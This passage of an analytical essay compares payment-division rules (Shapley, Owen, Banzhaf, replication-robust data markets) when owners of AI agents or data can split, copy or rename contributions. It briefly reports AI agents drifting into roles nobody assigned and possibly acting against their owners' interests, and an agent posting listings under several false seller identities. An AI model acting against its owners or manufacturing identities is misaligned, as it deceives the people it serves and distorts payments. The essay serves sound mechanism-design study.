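None of the individual cores is empty. If there are as many programs as presses, paying 1/2 for each unit is a core division. If one kind is scarcer, paying 1 for each unit of that kind and nothing for the other is a core division. The problem arises only because the divisions for different sets of skills must be consistent with each other. Yokoo and colleagues state that this problem can occur with four possible skills but not with three, though they omit their example for lack of space.

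Economists had already studied a closely related problem. In *Population Lorenz-Monotonic Allocation Schemes for TU-games*, Izquierdo, Montes and Rafels recount Yves Sprumont's 1990 proof that certain trading games have no *population monotonic* scheme, meaning a set of core divisions under which nobody's pay falls when more players join. This is true of every trading game with at least two sellers and two buyers in which every seller-buyer pair gains from trading. The programs and presses form such a game if each has a separate owner.

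### Relaxing the conditions

Yokoo and colleagues propose a fallback, the *least anonymity-proof core*, which always contains at least one rule. It still protects against manipulation but lets some groups receive less than they could produce alone, keeping the shortfall as small as possible. Ohta, Iwasaki and colleagues (2006) developed a related rule, the anonymity-proof nucleolus, in *A compact representation scheme for coalitional games in open anonymous environments*. It also always exists, and it rewards interchangeable skills equally.

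The smallest possible margin for the programs and presses is 1/4. When one program meets one press, at least one of them receives 1/2 or more. If it is the program, an owner of two programs must also receive at least 1/2, or the owner would hide one. At least one of those two programs therefore receives 1/4 or more. This leaves at most 3/4 for the press and the other program, although they could produce 1 on their own.

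One rule that achieves this margin gives half the value to the programs and half to the presses, divided equally among the units of each kind. With two programs and one press, each program gets 1/4 and the press gets 1/2. The press and one program together then get 1/4 less than they could produce without the other program. If A owns both programs, this shortfall matters little, because the printer can't use either one without A's consent. If two rival firms own them, the printer and either firm could leave the coalition and share the extra 1/4.

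Under this rule A gains nothing by starting a redundant copy, because its two programs together earn the same 1/2 as one. The anonymity-proof Shapley value doesn't have this property. In the game with one possible press and two possible programs, the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so a program working alone with the press receives

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3+1/6}=\frac15.$$

If A starts the second program and declares it, A's pay rises to 1/3. The job is still worth 1, and the extra 2/15 comes from B. Under a rule where nobody gains by hiding a skill, declaring another skill never lowers a party's pay. This does no harm while each party's skills are fixed, but it also lets a party raise its pay by making an extra copy that nobody needs.

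The payment also depends on how many copies the designer thinks possible. With $k$ possible programs, the press has a Shapley value of $k/(k+1)$ and each program $1/(k(k+1))$, so if only one program is present, it receives $1/(k^2+1)$ of the value. This share is 20% if the designer allows for two programs and just under 1% if the designer allows for ten. Starting the other nine would then raise A's pay to about 9%, although one program can do all the work.

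Ohta and colleagues compared their rule with the ordinary Shapley value in randomly generated games with 3 to 12 skills, and found that the two rules assigned only about a tenth of the value differently. The difference can be much larger when a skill has many possible copies. With ten possible programs and one present, the rules assign nearly half the value differently.

### Counting units of a skill

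A natural fix is to count how many units of each skill a party has, but much of the work on skills doesn't do this. In *Computing Cooperative Solution Concepts in Coalitional Skill Games*, Bachrach, Parkes and Rosenschein study games in which a group can complete a task if its members together have the required skills. A second translator adds nothing to a group that already has one, even if there are more manuals to translate. *It's Not Whom You Know, It's What You (or Your Friends) Can Do* (2019) extends the model to tasks that need several units of one skill. Each player still either has a skill or lacks it, so an owner with two copies of an agent would have to appear as two players.

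Counting by type would at least shorten the designer's list. With ten possible programs and ten possible presses, there are more than a million sets of labelled skills, but only 121 combinations if the value depends just on how many of each are present. *Concise Characteristic Function Representations in Coalitional Games Based on Agent Types* uses agent types to shorten the description of a game in this way, but does not examine whether anyone gains by making copies.

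Burnat and Davidson's work on training data comes closer to the missing case. In their model, data providers own multisets, collections in which the same item can occur more than once, and can submit copies or altered versions of their data. Duplicates stay in the training data when the value function measures a group's worth, so the function can reflect whether a copy helps, harms or has no effect. However, the model covers data, not running programs.

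Economists have long had a more general model, the *multi-choice game*, in which each player takes part at some level from zero up to a maximum and the value depends on everyone's level. The model has nothing to do with AI, but a level could stand for the number of copies an owner runs. *Convex Multi-Choice Cooperative Games and their Monotonic Allocation Schemes* (Brânzei, Tijs and Zarzuelo, 2007) gives an example in which the total value rises from 9 to 13 when the first player moves from level 1 to level 2. One of the paper's allocation schemes gives 3 of the extra 4 to that player and 1 to the other.

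Brânzei and colleagues prove that *convex* games of this kind have core divisions under which the payment for a given level never falls when anyone's level rises. A game is convex if raising a player's level adds at least as much value when the other players take part at higher levels. The game with programs and presses is convex if A owns all the programs and B all the presses, because an extra program is worth more when a press is free to use it. A and B can then split the value of each pair equally, and neither gains by hiding a copy.

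The contradiction disappears because A is now a single player, so B can't threaten to leave with only A's second program. But this also removes the protection against pooling. If two rival firms each own one program and face a single press, they receive nothing in any core division. They could receive 1/2 by registering as one player with two levels. To prevent this, the designer would have to know whether the two programs really have the same owner, and paying for skills was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

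## The view that owners should be counted

The third view counts all the agents that one owner controls as a single player. The main argument for it is that the owner collects all the payments and decides which groups the agents join, so A's translating and checking programs are one party no matter how many names they use.

Counting owners seems to fit how people run AI agents today. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, says the agents there have "delegated agency", meaning that people write the configuration files that determine how an agent responds and what it can do, and software carries out those instructions.

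Names are also much easier to change than owners. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents and around 17,000 human principals, which matches the original security research, Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Wiz, a cloud security company, found in January 2026 that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. The database's tables of agents and owners gave the average of 88 agents per owner. A short program could register millions more agents, because the site didn't limit the rate of sign-ups.

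The average is a poor guide to the typical owner. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had directed his own AI agent to register a million users. If the 1.5 million include that million, everybody else had about 30 agents each. Nobody had checked the identities behind the 17,000 owner accounts, so the number of people could be smaller. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, later counted only about 185,000 active agents, which suggests that most of the registered names did nothing. On such a site, a rule that gave every name an equal share would mostly reward whoever used a program to register the most names.

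Nag models ownership as a map that assigns each identity to exactly one principal, and defines a Sybil as any identity whose principal controls at least one other identity. By this definition, A1 and A2 are both Sybils, and so is a productive copy. The map shows where the money goes but not which identities do any work, so a rule based on owners still needs a way to decide how much each owner should get.

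### Dividing among owners first

In 1977 Guillermo Owen proposed a rule, now called the *Owen value*, for games whose players are already in groups, which he called unions. The rule divides the total in two steps. First, each union acts as a single player in a smaller game, the quotient game, and receives its Shapley value there. Then the union's members divide that amount using a second Shapley calculation, in which a subgroup's worth is what it would have received in the first step if it had taken the whole union's place.

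An equivalent method is to average marginal contributions over arrival orders, as the Shapley value does, but to use only the orders in which the members of each union arrive one straight after another. Take the job that needs skills $a$, $b$ and $c$, where agent 1 has $a$ and agent 2 has $b$ and $c$. When agent 2 enters each skill under its own name, there are six orders, and four of them keep $b$ and $c$ together:

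$$abc,\quad acb,\quad bca,\quad cba.$$

The last name to arrive adds 1. Name $a$ is last in two of the four orders, and $b$ and $c$ are last in one each, so the payments are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Agent 2 receives 1/2 in total, the same as it would under one name, whereas the ordinary Shapley value would give it 2/3. If agent 2 divided its work among $k$ indispensable names, each would receive $1/(2k)$ and the total would still be 1/2.

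He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give the general result behind this. If $B_p$ is a union, $M$ the set of unions and $v^{\mathcal B}$ the characteristic function of the quotient game, then

$$\sum_{i\in B_p}\mathrm{Ow}_i=\mathrm{Sh}_p(M,v^{\mathcal B}).$$

The right-hand side depends on what complete unions can produce, not on the names inside them, so an owner can't change its total by rearranging its names, provided the designer knows which names belong together.

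This doesn't contradict the proof by Yokoo and colleagues that no rule can satisfy equal pay, full payout and false-name-proofness together. The Owen value does not satisfy equal pay, since $a$ and $b$ add the same amount to every group but receive 1/2 and 1/4. Owen replaced equal pay with two weaker conditions. Members of the same union who add the same amount to every group receive the same payment, and so do whole unions that add the same amount in the quotient game.

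The second step determines the incomes of a union's members when they are separate people, but it is only bookkeeping when they are programs with one owner. It might still help the owner decide which programs to keep running.

Counting owners also removes the reason to hide a spare program. When A owns two interchangeable programs and B owns the press, the Shapley value for skills gives A 1/3 if A declares both programs and 1/2 if A hides one. If A is counted as a single player, A gets 1/2 either way. If the second program earns an extra $d$, A gains by declaring it, because A then gets $(1+d)/2$. In general, A's marginal contribution is the value that a set of owners can produce with A minus the value they can produce without A. Another program can raise the first amount and has no effect on the second, so A never loses by declaring it unless the program reduces what they can produce.

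### Paying for contributions or paying equal shares

The Owen value bases an owner's share on everything its agents contribute together. *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (Gonçalves-Dosantos and Alonso-Meijide, 2024) studies a different kind of rule, which gives every owner the same share. With $m$ unions, each receives $v(N)/m$, and its members divide that equally.

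Neither the Owen value nor equal division rewards an owner for using more names, and both give A 1/2 in the translation example. But if a third owner, C, joins with no ability that the job needs, the Owen value gives C nothing and leaves A and B with 1/2 each, while equal division gives all three 1/3.

The same distinction matters for interpreting an experiment in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Fernandez, 2026). The experiment's rules divide permission to act. Agents submit requests, and a gatekeeper approves them up to a limit. An owner's share is its fraction of all approvals, regardless of what the approved actions achieve.

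Fernandez ran three rules for approving requests, each for 500 steps, with four honest agents and eight Sybil agents under one adversary. The first rule approves requests in order of arrival until each agent has used up its own quota. The second lets the agents take turns. The third divides the total quota equally among the owners, and an owner's agents share one allowance. The adversary took 0.667 of the approvals under the first two rules, which count agents, because it had eight of the twelve. It took 0.333 under the third, which counts owners.

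That figure is one divided by the number of owners. There must have been three owners, so the four honest agents belonged to two of them. If each honest agent had had its own owner, the same rule would have given the adversary 0.2. Fernandez calls the criterion "actor-level proportionality", but it requires owners to receive nearly equal shares, regardless of what their agents do.

Fernandez also varied the number of Sybil agents from 1 to 16. The adversary's share rose from 0.20 to 0.80 under the per-agent rules and stayed at 0.333 under the owner quota. An adversary with a single agent therefore received a larger share under the owner quota, even though the quota is meant to restrain the adversary.

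Fernandez defines the total quota as the number of agents multiplied by a fixed allowance, so going from 12 agents to 20 would leave the adversary's share unchanged but raise every owner's quota by two thirds. If the limit exists to protect a server from overload, extra names still defeat it.

Now suppose the adversary's eight agents all do useful work, and every working agent completes a separate job worth 1. The twelve agents then produce 12, compared with 4 if the adversary's names are empty and only the honest agents work. Under the same rules for dividing the value, the owner of the eight would receive the following amounts.

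| Rule | Eight empty names, total 4 | Eight working agents, total 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share per agent | 2.67 | 8 |
| Equal share per owner | 1.33 | 4 |
| Owner paid for its contribution | 0 | 8 |

Eight workers produce exactly two thirds of the total, but that share is far too much for eight empty names. Splitting the total equally among owners is wrong in both cases, since an idle owner receives 1.33 and a productive one loses half of what it made. Equal shares also discourage owners from adding useful copies. Each further working agent adds 1 to the total but only 1/3 to its owner's pay, so an owner wouldn't start an agent that cost 0.5 to run, even though the group would gain 0.5 overall.

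Equal shares are easier to defend for permissions, the use Fernandez had in mind. If owners compete for time on a public server that none of them built, past contributions don't obviously entitle anyone to more of it. But eight agents with real tasks would still have to share one allowance, and whether that is fair depends on what the server is for.

### Providers who divide their data

Several existing rules for paying data providers already count owners. The shell company attack that Lee and colleagues describe works against these rules because they treat each subsidiary as a separate owner.

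The attack pays on average under a condition that economists call prudence. If $g_k$ is the amount that the $k$th data point adds to a model's expected performance, the condition is

$$g_k-2g_{k+1}+g_{k+2}>0.$$

In other words, the amounts fall by less each time.

Suppose A has two data points and B has one, and a model is worth 0.6 with one point, 0.8 with two and 0.9 with all three. As a single player, A adds 0.8 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins after B, so it receives the average, 0.55. If A enters its points through two subsidiaries, there are three equal players who receive 0.3 each, and A collects 0.6.

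With three interchangeable points and nothing produced without data, A's gain from dividing its data is one sixth of the expression above at $k=1$. Here the expression equals 0.3, so the gain is 0.05. For three indispensable skills it equals 1, so the gain is 1/6. The gain can also be negative. If any two points are enough to produce the full value, A receives all of it as one owner but only 2/3 after dividing its data.

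Lee and colleagues' remedy, the *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, adds up the Shapley values of a provider's data points. In the example it pays A 0.6 however many subsidiaries A has. Because the players are the data points, the designer needs to know who owns them only to direct the payments. The Owen value would instead keep A's payment at 0.55, provided the designer knew who owned the subsidiaries. Both rules stop A from gaining by using more names, but they assign different values to A's two points. The Owen value takes into account that one party owns both points and can withhold them together, whereas the Faithful Group Shapley Value assigns the same data the same amount whoever owns it.

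Lee and colleagues tested their rule on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after training it further on 30 logo images from each of four brands. They then split the Google images into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with the Sprite images, without changing the data. Under the rule that counts each group as one player, both brands' shares rose substantially. When the generator drew a Vodafone logo, Google and Sprite each earned more than Vodafone. Under the Faithful Group Shapley Value, the shares stayed stable.

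The rule's guarantee holds when providers regroup the same data. But a provider could also copy another provider's most valuable points and claim payment for them. Lee and colleagues consider it an open problem to prevent such copying for every kind of value function while still preventing shell company attacks.

### Hidden owners, false mergers and disobedient agents

This assumes that the record of ownership is correct. If A registers its checking program under a cousin's name, the Owen value treats the cousin as a third owner, and A's total share returns to 2/3. Burnat and Davidson point out that when a provider divides its data without repeating any of it, nothing in the examples links the parts, so evidence of common ownership has to come from elsewhere, such as linked accounts or identity checks.

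One reply is that a new owner costs more than a new name, since setting up a company involves fees and paperwork. On Moltbook, however, an owner was little more than an account. A company can also be used for many jobs, so its cost per job may be far below the 1/6 that A gains from each.

A better reply is that paying for contributions limits what a false owner can gain. A's cousin earns money only by supplying something the job needs. If every owner instead gets an equal share, one of three owners can raise its share from 1/3 to 1/2 by registering a second company that contributes nothing.

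Someone other than the recorded owner can also gain control of an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes attackers who take over other people's agents and use them as extra identities. This is serious when the agents are voting, but less serious when they are being paid, because the money still goes to the recorded owners unless the attacker can redirect it too.

The opposite problem is that separate owners can pose as one. *On the Payoff Mechanisms in Peer-Assisted Services with Multiple Content Providers* (2011) compares unions under the Owen value to labour unions, which form to strengthen their members' bargaining position. For example, the two rival translators can register together and raise their joint pay from 1/3 to 1/2, at the printer's expense. If they really have merged, and decide and earn as one, anyone who holds the owner view has to accept the result.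 But they need to know what the two have agreed to tell a merger from a cartel.

Owners can also lose by merging, which game theorists call the Harsanyi paradox. In the job with three indispensable skills, two of the three independent owners receive 2/3 between them but only 1/2 if they merge. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2012) describes a rule that avoids this loss in convex games by weighting each coalition by its size. The merged pair would have a weight of 2 against the third owner's 1 and keep its 2/3. That is reasonable for two people who have merged, but if each of A's programs counts as a member, A also gets 2/3 and can raise its weight by registering more programs.

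Agents may also fail to follow their owners' interests. *When Agents Talk* cautions that the behaviour of Moltbook's agents isn't simply human activity, even though people configure the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a finding by Riedl that agents prompted to think about what others might do settled into stable roles nobody had assigned. An agent like this might accept a bad price or favour somebody else's copy.

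Companies have the same trouble with employees, but it is still reasonable to count a company as one player because it signs the contracts and bears the losses. Likewise, if A's checking program lets errors through, the manuals are worth less and A's pay falls, so A has a reason to repair or replace the program. The comparison no longer holds if A can't overrule the agent or collect what it earns. The agent would then be a separate party, and A would no longer be its owner for the purpose of payment.

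## The view that duplicated contributions should be paid once

Copying a dataset costs almost nothing, and training on a second copy usually doesn't improve a model. This has drawn designers of markets for training data to a fourth view, that each distinct contribution should earn one payment, however many names it is supplied under. If A lists the same file under two names, the two listings split what one listing would have earned. Applying this view seems to require less information than counting owners, because comparing two files is easier than finding out who controls two accounts.

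### Listing the same data twice

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) describes a market where, for example, shops sell minute-by-minute counts of their visitors to a logistics company that wants to forecast demand. The company states what an improvement in accuracy is worth to it. The market trains a model on the shops' data and gives the company only the predictions. It charges the company for the improvement and divides the revenue among the shops.

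Suppose two competing sellers, A and B, have identical data and the revenue is 1. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A lists its data again under another name, each of the three identical listings gets 1/3, so A collects 2/3. The forecasts are no better and the buyer pays no more, so A's entire gain comes from B.

Agarwal and colleagues call a rule *robust to replication* if copying can't raise a seller's total pay by more than a small margin $\epsilon$:

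$$\psi^+(m)+\sum_i\psi^+(m_i)\;\le\;\psi(m)+\epsilon .$$

Here $m$ is the original listing, the $m_i$ are its copies, and $\psi$ and $\psi^+$ are the shares before and after copying. The margin allows for error because the market estimates Shapley values from a random sample of arrival orders.

To meet this condition, they reduce the Shapley value of any listing that resembles others. The market scores the similarity of each pair of listings from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. It then multiplies each listing's Shapley value by $e^{-\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the listing's total similarity to all the others and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the discount. With $\lambda=1$, A receives $1/(2e)$, or about 0.18, when one other listing is identical to its own. After A copies its data, each listing is identical to two others, and A's two listings together receive $2/(3e^2)$, or about 0.09, which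 is about half as much.

Even if nobody copies anything, though, this discount pays the two sellers a total of only $1/e$ of the revenue, about 37%, and nobody receives the rest. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a discount factor $f$ prevents gains from copying exactly when $(c+1)f(s+c)\le f(s)$ for every number of copies $c$. A weaker discount that halves the payment for each identical rival just meets this condition, and it pays the two honest sellers 1/4 of the revenue each, or half in total.

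If ownership of the listings is hidden, the market must leave some revenue unpaid to keep copying from being profitable. Agarwal and colleagues prove this by comparing a market where A lists its data twice with one where a third seller, C, independently has the same data. Either way, there are three identical listings. If the market pays out all the revenue and treats identical listings alike, C must receive 1/3, and so must A's copy. Yokoo and colleagues used the same kind of argument for a party that splits its skills.

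The conflict arises only when a rival has the same data. If only A has the file, the market can merge identical listings, calculate one Shapley value for the file, and divide it among A's names, so A's total stays the same however many names A uses. But if B also has the file and A lists it under two names, the market must divide one payment among three listings, with no way to tell whether they belong to two sellers or three. Paying once per contribution then also requires knowing who owns each listing.

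### Why the Shapley value rewards a redundant copy

Han and colleagues show that the problem extends well beyond identical sellers. They make two assumptions. The first is diminishing returns: a player adds at least as much to a small group as to any larger group that contains it. In symbols, whenever $S\subseteq T$ and player $i$ is in neither,

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\;\ge\;v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T).$$

The second, already mentioned, is that a replica adds nothing beside the original or another replica.

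Under these assumptions, A gains by copying. In any arrival order, only the first of A's listings adds anything, and the more listings A has, the earlier the first one tends to arrive. Fewer other players are then present, so with diminishing returns it adds more.

In an example from Han and colleagues, player $i$ works with players $p$ and $q$. It adds 3 if it arrives first, 2 if one of the others is already there, and 1 if both are. These cases are equally likely, so its Shapley value is 2. Now $i$ registers a replica. The chance that at least one of its two names arrives before both $p$ and $q$ is 1/2. The chance that exactly one of the others arrives before either name is 1/3, and the chance that both do is 1/6. The player's total pay becomes

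$$3\cdot\tfrac12+2\cdot\tfrac13+1\cdot\tfrac16=\tfrac73 .$$

The group produces no more than before, so $p$ and $q$ lose 1/3 between them.

With $k$ replicas, the total in this example is $3-2/(k+2)$. A second replica raises it to 2.5 and a third to 2.6. As $k$ grows, it approaches 3, the value that $i$ can produce alone. Han and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumptions, the copier's total pay never falls as it adds replicas, approaches what the copier could produce alone, and rises most with the first replica.

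Without diminishing returns, copying can reduce a party's pay. A translator adds nothing if it arrives before the printer, which is why declaring a spare translation program cut A's pay from 1/2 to 1/3. In that job, a party gains by splitting an ability into parts that are all needed and loses by duplicating it. A seller whose data can replace other people's data has the opposite incentive.

### Rules that remove the gain

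The Banzhaf value removes the gain by weighting all groups equally:

$$\mathrm{Bz}_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Suppose A adds one replica. Half of the groups that either listing could join already contain the other, and it adds nothing to those. Each listing therefore earns half of what the original earned by itself, and A's total is unchanged. With $k$ replicas, only one group in $2^k$ contains none of a listing's twins. There are $k+1$ listings, so copying multiplies A's total by

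$$\frac{k+1}{2^k}.$$

In the three-player example, $i$ earns 2 with no replica or one, 1.5 with two and 1 with three.

This calculation assumes only that replicas are redundant, so it also applies to the translator and the printer. A's two programs still earn 1/2 in total, but the printer now adds 1 to three of the four groups it could join, so its Banzhaf value rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The payments add up to 5/4 for a job worth 1, so someone must cover the extra 1/4.

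Leave-one-out, which pays each player the value the group would lose without it, penalizes copying more severely. In the three-player example, $i$ receives 1 at first and nothing once it has a replica, because removing either one alone leaves the group's value unchanged.

Han and colleagues also propose a *Robust Shapley value*, which reduces the weight of a player's contributions to small groups, where a copier gains most. It pays $i$ 1.5 before copying and 4/3 with one replica, so the protection also lowers honest players' pay.

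The table below applies the rules to A and B, the sellers with identical data. The figures follow from the definitions, with $\lambda=1$ for the similarity discount.

| Rule | A, one listing | A, two listings | B, before | B, after | Unpaid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Robust Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
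| Similarity discount | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Loss on removal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every rule that prevents A from gaining leaves some of the revenue unpaid. Scaling up the Banzhaf payments to distribute the rest would restore A's gain, as it does with splits.

Han and colleagues tested the rules on one set of forest-cover records and two sets of images. Three to five honest players and one copier each held part of the data. Neural networks trained on each group's combined data supplied the characteristic function. The copier's share of all payments grew with each replica under the Shapley value, but the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values were robust to the copying. Loss on removal gave erratic results because it relies on a single comparison and training a network involves chance.

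The experiments also supported the assumption about redundancy, since replicas added roughly nothing to groups so large that they had to contain another replica. But the honest players' data differed from the copier's. If a rival has identical data, the copier's share of the payments rises from 1/2 to 2/3 under the Banzhaf value, although the amount it receives stays the same.

### Honest sellers of the same data

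Honest sellers can also have the same data, like the two firms that bought the same customer file. One seller may even have bought the data from the other. *Profit Reallocation Mechanisms in Tree-based Data Trading* (2026) studies markets in which buyers resell data, which they can do because sellers keep the data they sell.

If such sellers are paid by loss on removal, both get nothing. Agarwal and colleagues call this "clearly undesirable", since the two datasets together may be very valuable. If either seller withdrew, the other would receive the full 1, so each does best to wait for the other to leave. The same bias appears when the overlap is partial. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) finds that loss on removal pays less than the Shapley value when two sellers' contributions are very similar, and more when they are complementary.

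The Banzhaf value works well for two identical sellers, who each get 1/2 of the file's value, but not for a larger number. Ten independent sellers of the same file would get 1/512 each, or about 2% of its value between them. The rule also reduces pay for redundancy that doesn't come from copying. Han and colleagues illustrate this with 20 possible sites for facilities such as hospitals. A site with few others nearby tends to rank higher under the Banzhaf value than under the Shapley value, because sites close to others are partly redundant.

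A copier can also lower a rival's pay under the Banzhaf value. A's second listing leaves A's total at 1/2 but cuts B's pay from 1/2 to 1/4. A third listing lowers A's total to 3/8 and B's pay to 1/8. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, warn about "spiteful" agents, who accept lower pay to reduce someone else's. A might also cut B's pay for profit. If B needs at least 0.3 to keep its data up to date, A's second listing drives B out of the market. A can then withdraw that listing and collect the full 1 as the only seller.

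Yet B's pay would also fall to 1/4 if the third listing belonged to C, an honest newcomer, and that would hardly be an attack. Whether B has a fair complaint depends on who owns the third listing, which the characteristic function doesn't show.

A defender of low pay for duplicates can reply that a duplicate is worth little to the buyer. Someone who already has the file would pay nothing for it again, and low pay encourages sellers to collect something new. Agarwal and colleagues make a similar case for their discount, which favours sellers with unique information. This is a good argument against paying extra for the second copy, but it leaves open who should be paid for the first, since that copy is worth 1 to the buyer and either seller can supply it.

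The reply also assumes that both sellers have already collected their data. Suppose that collecting it costs 0.3 and that a seller thinks there is a three-in-four chance that someone else will offer the same file. Under loss on removal, the seller can expect only 1/4, so it doesn't collect the data, and if others reason the same way, the buyer gets none. If the sellers shared one full payment instead, each could expect 5/8, which covers the cost.

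Someone also has to receive the unpaid revenue. Returning it to the buyer would resemble an ordinary market, where more competition lowers prices. If the market's operator keeps it, the operator profits from duplicates and has a reason to welcome them, or even to list some itself.

### Designs that protect the rival

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) proposes a market that discourages copying without a similarity discount by requiring every seller to also be a buyer. To contribute data, a party must submit its own prediction task and pay a fee based on how much its model could improve. The market later refunds any part of the fee not needed to cover the actual improvement, and pays the party for how much its data helped with the other tasks. A party that adds a false name can earn money from copied data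 under that name, but it must also pay for the improvement in that name's task, which offsets the income.

Falconer and colleagues object that requiring a prediction task from every seller is impractical. The proof by Ohrimenko and colleagues also assumes that datasets complement one another, so that a further dataset is worth more when others are present. This is the reverse of diminishing returns, although they say the assumption is sufficient but not necessary for their result.

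Falconer and colleagues aim to leave everyone's pay unchanged. They call a market *weakly* robust if copying never raises the copier's pay and *strictly* robust if copying leaves that pay unchanged. Strict robustness protects B only if the market also pays out all its revenue. Under the Banzhaf value, one replica leaves A's pay unchanged but halves B's.

Falconer and colleagues change how the market estimates a model's accuracy when some of its inputs are missing. The model needs a number for every input, so the market has to fill the gaps. Earlier designs filled them with values that fit the inputs still present. This gives a copy undeserved credit, because the original can be inferred from it. Their method instead draws the values without regard to the other inputs, so an input earns money only if the trained model uses it directly.

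They define a replica as the original data plus random noise. In a linear regression with enough observations, the original gets all the weight and the noisy replica none, so the replica earns nothing and A and B are paid as before. The market also pays out all its revenue, a combination that Agarwal and colleagues proved impossible for exact copies when the owners of the listings are unknown. The result depends on the noise, which distinguishes the replica from the original. If A submits an exact copy, any division of the weight between the two fits the data equally well, and the proof that the replica earns nothing no longer applies.

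When inputs are strongly correlated, the method may also test the model on combinations of values that never occur in practice. Payments can vary a lot when there are few observations, though less so as data accumulates. An honest seller with a noisier version of somebody else's data gets nothing, even though that version could keep the forecasts going if the better source failed. This is awkward because Falconer and colleagues liken the design to paying power stations to be available in times of need.

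More recent designs use evidence about where the data came from. Burnat and Davidson treat a cluster of similar data as one player, but still have to divide the cluster's payment. Equal shares per listing would give A 2/3 again, so their guarantee requires a division in which extra names don't help. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) links Shapley's condition of equal pay to anonymity, under which players who add the same amount are interchangeable. Its proposed rule departs from this. According to Burnat and Davidson, it uses priority weights and a record of which data derives from which, and pays originals and derivatives separately.

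Such a record, if accurate, could protect B from a copier. But the rule includes no way to verify the record, and a copier has a reason to claim to be the source. The record also doesn't help when two sellers collected the same data independently, since neither dataset derives from the other.

### How far the redundancy assumption reaches

The guarantees against copying all depend on the copies being redundant. Agarwal et al. and Ohrimenko et al. assume that repeating data leaves the model's performance unchanged. This holds exactly for some methods, such as a classifier that labels each new case by its single nearest example, but only approximately for others. Burnat and Davidson point out that ten copies of one example can shift a model if training gives that example ten times the weight.

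Han and colleagues allow for small departures from exact redundancy. Suppose a copier alters its replicas slightly, so that each adds at most $\epsilon$ to a group that already has another. With $k$ replicas, the copier then gets at most $(k+1)\epsilon$ more than it would with exact copies. This bound is reassuring if $\epsilon$ is tiny, as it would be for a photograph with a few changed pixels. They leave the general case of partial redundancy to future work.

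If A runs a second translation program that has its own manual to translate, $\epsilon$ is as large as the value of that manual, and the bound offers no useful protection. The theorems don't cover such a copy, so they don't imply that it should go unpaid. But a designer who measures only similarity could easily treat it as redundant. If two identical programs each did a separate job worth 1, a discount that halved each program's pay would leave A with 1 in total, the same as it could earn by running only one.

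## Whether the gain comes from extra work or from an extra name

When A starts a second translation program and registers it under a new name, A has more to offer and the division rule has one more name on its list. We can separate the effects of these changes by considering an intermediate step where A runs both programs under its old name. The *extra-work effect* is the change in A's pay when it goes from one program to two under one name. The *extra-name effect* is the further change when the second program gets its own name and everything else stays the same.

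The extra-name effect can be positive or negative, depending on what B does. The payments below are Shapley values unless another rule is named, and they follow directly from the definitions.

### A copy that works with a partner

In the *partner game*, A translates and B prints, and nothing sells without B. A's first program lets the two of them earn 1, and a second copy of the program adds $q$, between 0 and 1. The copy is redundant at $q=0$, while at $q=1$ there is a second manual to translate, worth as much as the first, and B has time to print both.

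With one program, A gets 1/2. With two programs under one name, A and B still need each other and together earn $1+q$, so A gets $(1+q)/2$.

With two names, each program is a separate player. A is then paid as it was when it declared two programs to a rule that pays for skills, and gets $(1+2q)/3$. The extra-work effect is $q/2$, and the extra-name effect is

$$\frac{1+2q}{3}-\frac{1+q}{2}=-\frac{1-q}{6}.$$

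A loses by giving the copy its own name unless the copy is fully productive. The job is worth the same whether or not the copy has its own name, so B gains whatever A loses.

### A copy that competes with a rival

In the *rival game*, B also owns a translation program, and neither party needs the other. The first program to join a group produces 1 and every further program adds $q$, whoever owns it. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies something close to the $q=0$ case in a marketplace where a single language-model agent posts equivalent but differently worded listings under several seller identities.

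With one program each, A and B produce $1+q$ and get half of it each. If A adds a second program under the same name, A contributes $1+q$ when it arrives first and $2q$ when it arrives after B, so it gets $(1+3q)/2$. The extra-work effect is exactly $q$, the value the program adds, and B's pay doesn't change. With two names there are three identical players sharing $1+2q$, and A collects two of the three shares, or $(2+4q)/3$. The extra-name effect is

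$$\frac{2+4q}{3}-\frac{1+3q}{2}=+\frac{1-q}{6}.$$

This time the money comes from B.

| A's pay | $q=0$ | $q=1/2$ | $q=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner game** | | | |
| One program | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two programs, one name | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Two programs, two names | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Extra-name effect | −1/6 | −1/12 | 0 |
| **Rival game** | | | |
| One program | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Two programs, one name | 1/2 | 5/4 | 2 |
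| Two programs, two names | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Extra-name effect | +1/6 | +1/12 | 0 |

In the $q=0$ column for the rival game, two identical sellers get 1/2 each under the Shapley value because each sometimes arrives first. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), a paper on training teams of language-model agents, claims instead that an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost no credit under the Shapley value. That is true of the duplicate's marginal contribution when it arrives last.

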